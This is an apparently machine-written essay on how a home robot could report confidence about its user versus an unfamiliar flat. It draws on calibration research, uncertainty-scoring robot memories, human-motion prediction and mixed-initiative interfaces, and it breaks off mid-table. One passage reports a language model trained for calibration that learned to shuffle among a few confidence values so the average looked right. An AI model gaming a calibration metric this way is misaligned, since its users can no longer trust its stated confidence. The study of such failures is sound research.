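# When a robot should say it knows a person better than its surroundings

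## What it means to know a person better than a place

A home robot relies on estimates about the person it serves, such as what she likes, when she gets up, and what she will probably ask for next. It also relies on estimates about its surroundings, such as where the walls are, where it is standing, and what the cupboards hold. The two sets of estimates come from different observations, and one can be good while the other is poor. Designers have to decide whether the robot should tell its user about that difference, and if so when and in what words, or whether a standing warning that it can make mistakes is enough.

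A robot might work in one woman's house for a year and then move with her to a rented flat. On the first morning there, it could predict that she will want strong tea with milk and no sugar at half past seven, but it would not know where the cups are.

### The person model and the surroundings model

The robot's person model consists of its stored estimates of the woman's preferences, routines, way of speaking and likely next actions. Its surroundings model consists of its stored map of the flat and its estimates of its own position on that map, what objects there are and where they are. Saying that the robot "knows" her better than the flat means only that its person model currently gives better predictions than its surroundings model. It doesn't imply that the robot is acquainted with her or understands her as a human would.

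The robot already has some knowledge of its surroundings on the first morning in the flat. *Knowledge Representation for Robots through Human-Robot Interaction* (2013) divides a robot's knowledge of places into two layers. One contains specific facts that the robot has gathered about a particular environment. The other contains general facts, such as that fridges are in kitchens, which the robot uses only when it lacks a specific one. If it has already come across a fridge in the living room, it goes there. The robot had a year's worth of specific facts about the old house, but in the flat it has to rely on general ones, such as that cups tend to be in kitchen cupboards. That is a reasonable guess, but the robot would make it in any flat.

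When a user moves house, a robot's model of her carries over better than its model of her home, though part of it may no longer apply. *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025) describes a robot that learns a user's preferences as weights tied to rooms, so that "cup on the living-room table" carries a different weight from "cup on the dining-room table". For a user who has moved, such weights partly describe the old home. She will still take her tea the same way, but she may put the cup down somewhere different. A robot that claims to know her habits on the first morning in the new home is therefore claiming slightly too much, unless it can separate the habits that depended on the old rooms from those that did not.

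A robot's report could draw on its internal state variables, which are quantities it computes while running. The most familiar is a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is according to the robot's model. Suppose the person model gives 0.9 to "milk, no sugar" and 0.1 to "milk and sugar", while the surroundings model spreads its probability evenly over eight cupboards where the cups might be. Entropy, measured in bits, expresses how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. The entropy is about half a bit for the tea and three bits for the cups, but these figures are not yet a fair comparison, because eight cupboards allow more spread than two ways of drinking tea. Low entropy also does not mean that the robot is right. A robot that mistook the utility room for the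 kitchen could put nearly all its probability on the wrong cupboard.

### How a calibrated robot can still be useless

Whether a system's confidence ratings are useful depends on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. For example, a rating of 80% on a set of predictions is well calibrated if 80% of them are correct (Servajean and Servajean, 2026, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*). Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how much higher the system's confidence is when it is right than when it is wrong.

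The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In their example, GPT-3.5, an older language model, scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, so it discriminated moderately well even though its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

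The opposite failure matters more in the flat. Suppose that in the first week the robot makes 50 predictions about the woman, of which 45 come true, and 50 about where things are, of which 15 come true. It is right 60% of the time overall. If it attaches 60% confidence to every prediction, its calibration for the week is perfect, but its discrimination is zero. The woman hears "sixty per cent" about both the tea and the cups, so she can't tell which to check.

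Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that always reporting a confidence equal to overall accuracy gives a calibration error of exactly zero on the standard metric. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, warns of the same problem. Servajean and Servajean call a confidence score "entirely uninformative" if it does not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

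Suppose the robot in the example instead attaches 90% to each prediction about the woman and 30% to each prediction about the flat. Its predictions and mistakes are the same as before, and it is still perfectly calibrated, but AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. The whole gain comes from showing that the robot is better at predicting her than the flat. All 50 guesses about locations carry the same 30%, so these scores don't separate the 15 correct guesses from the 35 wrong ones. The woman can use the scores to decide which topics to check, but not which cupboard to open.

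Good discrimination does not make up for bad calibration either. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. These ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, yet a listener who hears "99%" will act on a wrong answer as if it were almost certainly right.

This problem also occurs in real systems. Wang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell during training, but its discrimination did not improve. The model had learned to shift its answers among a few frequently used confidence values until the average was right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A robot with the same flaw would sound nearly as sure about the kitchen in the flat as it had about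 the one in the old house.

Adjusting the confidence figures afterwards will not improve discrimination. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected overconfident models by temperature scaling, a single setting that softens all of a model's probabilities together. They note that this brings confidence into line with accuracy but does not change the ranking of the answers, and so leaves discrimination the same. These experiments used quiz and mathematics questions, so their results do not show how any home robot would score. The same reasoning still applies to a robot, because it requires only predictions, confidence figures and outcomes.

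### Three sentences the robot could use

Back in the kitchen, the woman has asked for tea. The robot could say, "I can sometimes make mistakes." This is a general disclaimer, a warning that is the same in every situation. It was as true in the old house as it is here, and no internal state variable affects it. It gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't help her decide where. She can either supervise everything, including the tea the robot has made correctly for a year, or carry on as before.

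The robot could say, "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in." This is a specific disclosure, one that identifies what the system is unsure of in the present situation. The person then knows she can point to the cupboard, fetch a cup herself, or tell the robot to go and look. The disclosure is also easy to check, since someone will soon open the right cupboard. But it covers only the cups, not the kettle, the fuse box or the loose tile by the door, and a robot that disclosed each gap separately would talk for too long.

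Or it could say, "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen." This covers more situations, including ones that have not come up yet. It gives her reason to keep trusting the robot about what she wants and when, and to guide or watch it in anything that depends on where things are. But she can't tell from this how accurate the robot is about either. The sentence would be true if the robot were right 95% of the time about her and 90% about the kitchen, when she would hardly need to guide or watch it, but also if those figures were 40% and 20%, when she shouldn't trust it with either. She also still has to work out which tasks depend on the robot's model of her, which on its model of the kitchen, and which, like making tea, on both.

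The robot's fourth option is to say nothing and open the cupboards. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, where the robot lacks information, from ambiguity, where an instruction fits more than one thing, and vagueness, where a word such as "thoroughly" has no clear boundary. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a toy car under a table, but the car is out of the robot's view, so the robot should move to get a better look. The missing cups are the same kind of problem. If the woman had asked for "my cup" and three of hers were on the counter, looking harder would not have helped, and the robot would have needed to ask which one she meant.

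### Robots that come close

Robots have been putting their uncertainty into words for about twenty years. Mavridis and Roy's *Grounded Situation Models for Robots* (2006) described a robot arm at the MIT Media Laboratory that talked with a person about coloured objects on a table. One design goal was for the robot to be able to answer "Probably at the left, but maybe not" when someone asked about an object it had not seen for a while.

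The robot stored an object's position as a set of probabilities over small patches of the table. While the camera could see the object, nearly all the probability was on one patch. Once the camera turned away, the program gradually spread the probability to neighbouring patches, because someone might have moved the object. Its probabilities for colour spread out much more slowly. The program then added up the probabilities of the patches in each verbal category, such as "left" or "center", and used fixed rules to choose the wording. If the likeliest category had a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the robot answered "most probably at the" followed by the category. If the probabilities were almost equal, as judged by their entropy, it answered "I have no idea". These rules are an early verbaliser, the component that turns internal state variables into a sentence.

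Mavridis and Roy admit that they set the thresholds arbitrarily. They judged the system by what it could do, including the first two of five parts of a language test for children, and did not measure whether its hedged answers helped anyone. The arm also covered only half of what the rented flat requires, because its model of the human had a body and a visual point of view but no habits. Slow leakage would also not suit a change of address, which makes every stored location wrong at once.

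When the humanoid in the later *DAC-h3* (2017) fails to recognise a face, it discloses this by asking, "I do not know you, who are you?" Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues built another robot, Leolani, in Amsterdam and described it in *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world* (2019). Leolani keeps facts about people and places in one memory. It compares the objects around it with those it has recorded elsewhere, and if nothing matches, it assumes that it is somewhere new and asks for the name of the place. It also reports uncertainties and conflicts in what it has stored. When they wrote the paper, Leolani had gathered 296 statements from 26 people, and Vossen and colleagues had not yet evaluated their quality. Leolani has the kinds of information it would need to say that it knows a person better than a place, but it never compares the two.

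*Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes the closest comparison, a mobile robot that asks a human whether it is competent in an unfamiliar corridor. The human says yes, because the robot detects people well there, and the robot extends that answer to similar corridors. When it enters a laboratory, it has no basis for a judgement, so it asks again and learns that it is not competent, because it cannot detect the people in the room. This robot distinguishes places where it works well from places where it does not, whereas the rented flat example requires a distinction between knowing a place and knowing a person.

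All these systems concentrate on the robot's own doubt. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that doubt passes both ways, in a loop of six steps. The human interprets the uncertainty the robot expresses, has uncertainty of her own, and expresses it; the robot detects hers, has its own, and expresses that in turn. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. It also treats the robot's own uncertainty as directly measurable, as the accuracy of a prediction, but a confidence figure can be a poor guide to accuracy in both of the ways described above. The loop is still useful because the woman has moved too. If her son unpacked the boxes, she may not know where the cups are either, and then asking her would not help the robot.

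No known robot or study uses a comparative sentence such as "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen." Whether a robot should ever say this is therefore a design question.

Designers could take one of three views. The first is that the robot should report each part of its knowledge separately, telling the woman how sure it is about her tea and how sure it is about the cupboards. The second is that it should speak only when doing so would change what she does, so it would stay quiet on mornings when the cups are already on the counter. The third is that a fixed general warning is safer, because a robot that claims to know her well may be wrong, and she may believe it.

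## The view that a robot should report each part of its knowledge separately

To bring the woman her tea on the first morning in the flat, the robot has to be right about what she wants and about where the cups are. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right about the tea and, independently, a 30% chance of being right about the cups. Its chance of getting both right is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. If another robot knew the kitchen well but had only just met her, and the two figures were swapped, its chance would also be 28.5%.

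The best argument for separate reports is that she should respond differently to these two robots. If she shows her own robot the right cupboard, its chance of success rises from 28.5% to 95%. If she reminds it about the milk instead, the chance rises only to 30%. For the robot that has just met her, the reminder helps and showing it the cupboard makes almost no difference. If a robot gives her only the overall figure, even a well-calibrated one, she has to guess which kind of help it needs, and a wrong guess barely improves its chance of success.

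She is also likely to guess wrong. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that people are good at inferring what other people can do, but that this ability does not carry over to machines. A housekeeper who had made her tea correctly for a year could almost certainly find the cups in a strange kitchen, but the same record is very weak evidence that the robot could. Unless the robot says that the kitchen is its weak point, she may trust it there because it made her tea correctly elsewhere.

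### What the robot has seen in the flat

To report separately on its surroundings, a robot needs internal state variables that show which of its stored descriptions are doubtful. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2025) presents DAAAM, a robot memory that stores descriptions but doesn't record which are doubtful. DAAAM divides colour and depth images into segments, follows each segment from frame to frame, and places the resulting object on a 3D map. A captioning model then describes the object. The memory is a scene graph, which is a network of objects, patches of floor and larger regions, each with a position, a description and a record of when the robot saw it.

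Captioning is slow, so DAAAM captions each object from only one frame. For each short stretch of video, it finds the smallest number of frames that together show every object and sets the limit at one more than that. Within this limit, it chooses frames and assigns objects to them to maximize the total quality of the views. A view scores well if the object is large and near the centre of the image.

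With only one caption per object, the robot cannot detect a bad one. If the chosen frame shows a coffee machine half hidden by a fruit bowl and the model calls it a toaster, DAAAM stores a toaster. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) extends DAAAM to find such entries. The extended version, UQ-DAAAM (for "uncertainty quantification"), captions each object from three views and measures how much the captions differ.

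A text encoder turns each caption into a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. Captions with similar meanings produce arrows that point in similar directions. Three descriptions of a toaster produce arrows that point in nearly the same direction, while the arrows for "toaster", "bread bin" and "radio" are more spread out.

Three captions can also agree when each is a poor guess, so UQ-DAAAM takes account of incoherence within a view. The captioning model builds a sentence out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. If $p$ is the average probability over a caption, UQ-DAAAM stretches that caption's arrow to the length

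$$\gamma = e^{\alpha(1-p)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much incoherence counts. With $\alpha = 1$, a caption with an average probability of 0.9 gets an arrow of length 1.11, and one with 0.5 gets an arrow of length 1.65.

The uncertainty score measures the volume that the stretched arrows span:

$$u = \log\det\left(Z^{\top}Z + \lambda I\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a table with one arrow in each column, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Apart from $\lambda$, the determinant is the square of the volume. It grows as the arrows get longer or their directions become more different.

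With two captions, the volume is an area. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when the captions mean the same. The squared area is $\gamma_1^2\gamma_2^2(1-c^2)$. Two captions with very different meanings ($c = 0.2$) but high token probabilities (0.9 each) score 0.36. Two captions with similar meanings ($c = 0.9$) but low token probabilities (0.5 each) score 0.34. A robot that stored only the combined score could not tell these cases apart, so on this view it should store both the similarity in meaning and the token probabilities.

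UQ-DAAAM then gives every object above a set threshold up to two extra views. Captioning all the remaining frames to find the most useful ones would take too much computation, so it picks the frames with the highest DAAAM quality rating. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-rated view is at least as likely to lower the score as a lower-rated one. However, they assume something very close to this conclusion, namely that better-rated views tend to produce captions that are more coherent and fit better with the earlier ones.

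Finally, a language model merges the captions into one description. Its instructions are to use only what the captions contain, to prefer the extra views where they conflict with the original three, and to keep conflicts among the original three as alternatives, such as "white or gray". In one example, the captioning model described a distant animal sculpture variously as a person with a lanyard, a landscape painting, and a mannequin in a brown coat. From two closer views, it described a giraffe and a horse, and the merged description kept both. A home robot could make nearly the same description a specific disclosure by saying, "That is either a giraffe or a horse."

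### How much the extra views helped

Zhang and colleagues tested UQ-DAAAM on recordings from a university campus. It annotated 18,298 objects and selected 6,324 of them (34.6%) for extra views. The mean normalised uncertainty score fell from 0.56 to 0.32, though they do not say whether this mean covers all objects or only the selected ones. Of the objects whose scores started above the threshold, 92.3% ended at or below it, which they count as resolved. Giving the same number of extra captions to objects with poor views resolved 34.2%, and giving them to objects chosen at random resolved 5.6%.

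This comparison favours UQ-DAAAM, which chooses objects by the same score that measures its success. The other two methods can use much of their budget on objects that were never above the threshold. Part of the fall may also come from the formula. If a new caption has the highest possible token probability, its arrow has length 1, and adding it can't noticeably raise the raw score, whatever the caption describes. Among equally coherent captions, one that repeats what the earlier captions contained lowers the score most. A clear view that corrected three mistaken captions would therefore lower the score less than a view that repeated their mistake.

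Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not the same as correctness. In one of their examples, an extra view showed a bicycle rack more clearly, but the captioning model labeled it a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The score still fell, from 0.891 to 0.822.

Question answering is a fairer test because the uncertainty score isn't used in the marking. A language model used the robot's memory to answer questions about what the robot had seen, where and when. Accuracy rose from 71.1% with DAAAM to 76.1% with UQ-DAAAM. Using the extra captions on objects the robot had seen poorly gave 73.8%, so about half the gain came from looking again at those objects. The mean position error fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres overall, but rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest recordings.

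Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was 0.85, 0.75 and 0.76 on three sets of questions about single pictures. If that result carries over from pictures to rooms, it is good enough for a robot to say which of its descriptions deserve a second look.

In the flat, such a score would cover only what the robot has seen. The cups are behind closed doors, so they have no captions and no score. The robot needs a different internal state variable for them, such as the entropy of its probabilities over the eight cupboards. A robot that reported only its UQ-DAAAM scores could describe every object on the worktop with confidence but say nothing about where the cups are, which is what it most needed to ask.

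### How well the robot's model fits her

For the person, the robot can keep track of how well its model explains what she has just done. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for a small drone flying near someone on foot. The drone assumes that the human is heading for a certain goal and gives each possible step a value $Q$, which is higher the more directly the step leads there. It then predicts a step $u$ from position $x$ with probability

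$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the prediction favours the best steps. When $\beta$ is 0, every step is equally likely. When it is large, nearly all the probability is on the most direct step.

Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ a rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that the human acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a human who seems irrational may be responding to a goal or an obstacle that the robot does not know about. A robot with a low $\beta$ would therefore do better to report on itself, with "I can't predict you very well at the moment", than to say "you are behaving oddly", which blames the woman for the robot's ignorance.

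The drone does not settle on one value of $\beta$. It keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values, and after every step it revises them by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Suppose a home robot expects a woman to walk to the kettle. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\beta$ be either 2, if its model of her fits well, or 0, if the model doesn't help predict what she does. She can step towards the kettle ($Q = 0$), sideways ($Q = -1$) or away from it ($Q = -2$). If $\beta$ is 2, these steps have probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If $\beta$ is 0, each has a probability of one third. The robot starts out 80% sure that $\beta$ is 2.

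She steps away from the kettle. For $\beta = 2$, the numerator is 0.016 × 0.8, or about 0.013. For $\beta = 0$, it is 0.333 × 0.2, or about 0.067. Dividing each by their sum gives 16% for $\beta = 2$ and 84% for $\beta = 0$. This one unexpected step cuts the robot's confidence in its model from 80% to 16%, whereas a step towards the kettle would have raised it to 91%.

The robot's predictions widen as a result. Before the surprise, it gave a 76% chance that she would step towards the kettle next. Afterwards it gave 42%, with the rest spread over the other directions, so it left her more room. Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities drift slowly back towards being equal between observations, so that old steps count for less than recent ones.

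They tested the method by replaying 48 walks by 16 people while a simulated drone crossed the same space. Some drones updated $\beta$, while others kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all the drones did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that was not on the drone's map, the updating drone generally stayed further from them and still reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the drone did not know about, the updating drone kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster.

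The coffee spill also shows a problem with separate reports. The drone lost confidence in its model of the human, but the human was behaving sensibly and the drone didn't know about the spill. If a home robot turned $\beta$ directly into a sentence, it would tell the woman that it was unsure about her when it was unsure about her flat. That would happen often in the first week, with boxes in the hall and a loose tile by the door. She would then try to correct the wrong thing, which separate reports are supposed to prevent.

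It might help for a robot to track its confidence in more detail. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a probability for every combination of $\beta$ and goal, so a robot can be confident about how someone walks to one place and not to another. The method runs many simulated walks in parallel on a graphics processor, which lets it update its predictions for several people at once, 125 times a second. A home robot could extend this method by checking whether it loses confidence at the same spot whichever goal a person is heading for. If so, it could suspect a problem with the floor before doubting its model of the person.

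Both teams predicted where people would walk, not what they like or when they get up. The same update could in principle apply to any choice that the robot can list and score, including milk or no milk. But the robot gets many observations a second when someone is walking and only one a day at breakfast, so it could take much longer to notice that a habit had changed.

### Whether the robot can do the job

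A robot might know a lot about the woman and the flat but still be bad at making tea there. To assess a whole task, Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) presented an earlier version. They designed it mainly for systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the reward for reaching it. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang. A human supervisor who doesn't know how the software works must decide whether to send the truck out.

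FaMSeC divides the truck's confidence in itself into five factors. The last column applies them to the flat.

| Factor | What it measures | On the first morning in the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | How well the system has translated the user's wishes into a task | Whether "tea" means her usual tea |
| Model and data validity | How closely the system's model matches what it observes | Whether the stored map and objects match this kitchen |
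| Solver quality | How good the plan is, given the model and the shortcuts taken in planning | Whether the robot has found a sensible order for searching the cupboards |
| Expected outcome | How the range of likely results compares with what the user would accept | Whether the tea will arrive soon enough |
| Past experience | What the system's record on similar tasks implies for this one | A year of making tea in the old house and none here |

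These factors distinguish between not knowing what is there and not knowing what to do about it. If the robot cannot identify a jar, it needs a closer look or information from the woman. If it has identified everything but planned a poor search, it needs more computing time, and nothing she tells it about the jar will help. But FaMSeC does not assess the robot's knowledge of the person and its knowledge of the surroundings separately. To report on each, a robot would have to work out model validity once for its model of the person and again for its model of the surroundings.

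Israelsen and colleagues give the outcome factor in full. The system simulates the task many times, 10,000 times in one of the truck examples, and compares each result with the minimum that the user would accept. It then calculates the average surplus over that minimum, counting any result below it as zero, and the average shortfall in the same way. In its simplest form, the outcome factor is

$$I_O = \frac{\text{surplus} - \text{shortfall}}{\text{surplus} + \text{shortfall}}$$

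The factor runs from −1, when every result falls short of the minimum, to 1, when none does. In one example, a system is equally likely to gain 25 or lose 5, and the minimum is 0. The average surplus is 12.5 and the average shortfall is 2.5, so the factor is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67.

Suppose the woman wants her tea within ten minutes. In 100 simulated mornings in the flat, the robot is four minutes early 70 times and six minutes late 30 times. Averaged over all 100 mornings, the surplus is 2.8 minutes and the shortfall is 1.8, so the factor is 0.22. In the old house, the robot might have been six minutes early 95 times and two minutes late five times, for a factor of 0.97. But if she were willing to wait 16 minutes in the flat, the factor would rise to 1. Because the factor depends on her patience as well as the robot's ability, the robot should mention the time limit when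 it reports how confident it is.

Even on this one factor, two robots can score the same and differ in a way that matters to her. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive value can result from frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or from a rare large gain with frequent small losses. A robot that is one minute early on 98% of mornings and twenty minutes late on the other 2% scores 0.42, and so does one that is a minute early on 71% of mornings and a minute late on the rest. She might want a warning about only the first robot. Israelsen and colleagues suggest calculating the factor separately for different kinds of outcome, which in the flat could mean one figure for lateness and another for breakages.

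A bigger weakness is that the robot simulates the task with its own model. If it has mistaken the utility room for the kitchen, its simulated mornings may all go well, and the outcome factor will be close to 1. The model-validity factor should catch this mistake, and the past-experience factor should lower the robot's confidence in a kitchen where it has never worked. These two factors are the most likely to show that the flat is unfamiliar, but Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for expected outcome and solver quality. For the other three factors, they discuss the difficulties and suggest approaches.

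### A report for the first morning

Suppose the robot has all these methods and has spent an hour in the flat. It gives a probability of 0.9 to tea with milk and no sugar. It has captions for twelve objects on the worktop, two of them with scores above the threshold. Its probabilities for the cups are even across eight cupboards, and its outcome factor for tea within ten minutes is 0.22. A simple verbaliser with one template for each quantity could produce this:

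"I'm fairly sure I know how you like your tea. I don't know which cupboard the cups are in, and I can't identify two of the things on the worktop. I'll probably be done in ten minutes, but I might be late."

She can respond differently to each part of the robot's report. She can leave the tea to the robot, point to a cupboard, name the two objects, or decide that she isn't in a hurry. The report leaves out the robot's confidence in its predictions of her movements because she has been stepping round boxes all morning, and a low figure would probably reflect the boxes.

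The report also omits the sentence "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen." She may well conclude this herself, but the robot has not calculated it. The robot has a probability, a volume of caption arrows and a ratio of minutes, and it would need to put them on a common scale before it could rank them. Using templates also avoids the question of whether a language model would describe these quantities accurately.

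### Whether she would have to listen to too much

An obvious objection is that a full report would be too long to listen to. If the flat contains 200 objects and the robot is unsure of the same share of them as UQ-DAAAM was on the campus, it has 69 objects to mention. At four seconds each, that takes more than four and a half minutes, not counting anything it has to say about the woman or the cupboards.

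Supporters of separate reports can answer that the robot should keep its estimates separate but doesn't have to say them all aloud. Making tea involves perhaps five objects, so it can leave its doubts about other objects for later. It can start with the one where help would make the most difference to its success. In the example at the start of this section, showing the robot the cupboard adds 66.5 percentage points to its chance of success, and reminding it about the milk adds 1.5, so it should ask about the cups and leave out the milk. She can ask for the other estimates, or look them up on a screen if the robot has one.

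Israelsen and colleagues give a related reason for keeping the number of parts small. A system that performs complex tasks relies on so many assumptions that checking each one could take more computation than the task itself. Human supervisors don't usually check such assumptions before delegating a job either. FaMSeC therefore groups them into five factors. Experiments are needed to learn how people respond to such reports, but the framework shows that separate reporting does not require a long list.

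Grouping brings back some of the original problem, because "I know most of the things in this kitchen" hides which ones the robot doesn't know. A sensible rule would be to combine doubts only when she would deal with them in the same way. The two unidentified objects on the worktop can share a sentence because she would name both, but the cups need their own because she would deal with them by pointing.

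This rule works only for doubts the robot has represented. The robot cannot rank a loose tile that is not on its map, just as the drone could not allow for the coffee spill. The woman may have noticed the tile when she moved in, but she has no reason to mention it if the robot reports only on the cups. She might mention it if the robot adds that it has seen this kitchen for only an hour.

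## The view that a robot should speak only when it would change what someone does

The robot would take about fifteen seconds to give the first-morning report, and most of it wouldn't change what the woman does. She was already leaving the tea to the robot, and a warning that the tea might be late is useful only if she has somewhere to be. But the sentence about the cups would get her to point at a cupboard.

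On the second view, the robot should have said only that sentence. Listening takes attention, and she can't tell whether a remark matters until she has heard it. If most of the robot's remarks don't matter, she has reason to stop listening, and then she will miss the one that does. The robot should therefore stay silent by default, and speak when it expects the benefit of her acting differently to outweigh the interruption.

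### Acting, asking or staying silent

This idea is older than home robots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could open the calendar, ask whether she wanted it opened, or do nothing.

To choose, LookOut gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and averages the values according to their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected value of opening it is

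$$p \times (\text{value if she wants it}) + (1-p) \times (\text{value if she doesn't})$$

The same sum gives the expected value of asking and of doing nothing, and LookOut picks the action with the highest value. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.8 if she wants the calendar, since the question delays her slightly, and 0.7 if she doesn't. LookOut should then do nothing when $p$ is below 27%, ask when $p$ is between 27% and 78%, and open the calendar when $p$ is above 78%.

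These thresholds depend on the user's attention. If she is busy and an unwanted question is worth only 0.5, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 38% and 71%. Horvitz also let users set the values or the thresholds. He describes the design in detail but doesn't measure whether people got more done with it.

### A rule for the flat

LookOut's doubt was about what the user wanted, while the robot's doubt in the flat is about where the cups are, but the calculation is the same. Let $p$ be the robot's confidence that its best guess is right, $L$ the loss from an error that speaking would prevent, and $c$ the cost of interrupting her. If the robot stays silent, it expects to lose $(1-p)L$. If it speaks, it loses $c$ for certain and avoids the error. It should therefore speak when

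$$(1-p)L > c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a wrong search wastes three minutes and an interruption takes half a minute. The threshold is $1 - 0.5/3$, or about 0.83, so the robot should speak if it is less than 83% sure where the cups are. If the cups are equally likely to be in any of eight cupboards, its best guess has a 12.5% chance of being right. The expected loss from searching is then 2.6 minutes, so it should ask. If it can see the cups on the counter and is 99% sure of them, the expected loss is about two seconds, so it should make the tea without asking.

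Under this rule, the robot also says nothing about the milk. It is 90% confident, and making the tea again would take four minutes, so the expected loss from staying quiet is 0.4 minutes, slightly less than the loss from asking. In its first week with her, when it might have been 50% sure, the expected loss would have been two minutes, so asking would have been right.

This depends on several assumptions. One is that the robot's confidence is calibrated. If it is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will stay quiet even though the search takes 1.2 minutes on average. Another is that speaking prevents the whole loss, which requires her to hear the question, know the answer and give it correctly. If there is only a 50% chance of that because her son unpacked the boxes, the benefit of asking halves and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.67.

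The rule also counts a minute of the robot's time the same as a minute of hers. If she is reading in the next room, the robot might open cupboards for three minutes without taking any of her time, whereas a half-minute conversation would interrupt her. And the rule counts only today's loss. If she says how she likes her eggs, the robot can use the answer for years, so the question may be worth asking even when the benefit to one breakfast wouldn't justify it.

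Finally, the rule overlooks that the robot often has an easier way to avoid the error than speaking. It can look again, as UQ-DAAAM does with doubtful objects, or attempt less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. In the flat, the robot could boil the kettle, put the milk out and leave the cup to her.

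### What "I know your habits" would have to change

When the robot says "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen," it isn't asking for anything, so the sentence is worth saying only if it changes what she does next. It could do that in two obvious ways.

Suppose she is about to repeat her instructions because she thinks the move may have wiped the robot's memory, and going through her breakfast preferences again would take her a minute. If the robot's sentence takes half a minute of her attention and stops her, it is worth saying when there is more than a 50% chance that she would have repeated them. After a year of the robot making her tea correctly, the chance is probably much lower. It would be higher with a visiting carer, who has never seen the robot make breakfast. In both cases, "I know how she likes her breakfast" would be enough without the comparison with the kitchen.

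The comparison matters if she has to choose what to supervise. Suppose she has time to watch the robot either make the drink or find the cup, and would catch any mistake in the task she watched. With the figures above, watching it make the drink saves 0.4 minutes on average, and watching it look for the cup saves 2.6. If the sentence makes her watch the search instead of the drink, it saves her another 2.2 minutes. It is therefore worth half a minute of her time if there is at least a 23% chance that she would otherwise have watched the drink. If she would have watched the search anyway, because the kitchen is obviously new to the robot, the sentence saves no time.

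Even then, the robot could instead ask "Which cupboard are the cups in?", which takes about as much effort and means she doesn't have to watch it search at all. The comparative sentence is more useful only when she faces a whole morning of kitchen tasks that no single question would cover.

### Eight questions instead of 62

CoBot, a wheeled robot that led visitors to their meetings at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early test of asking less. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) describe it in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*. CoBot had no arms and sometimes lost track of where it was. When it was lost, it could ask the visitor, who answered by clicking on a map.

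CoBot estimated its position from wifi signals and kept many guesses at once. It could be uncertain because its guesses had a spread of more than two metres, or because they called for different next moves, for example if some put it before a turning and others put it after. Rosenthal and colleagues sent it through a schedule of twelve meetings, a route of about 800 metres, under four rules for when to ask.

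| CoBot asked when | Requests | In corridors | Seconds spent waiting for help |
|---|---|---|---|
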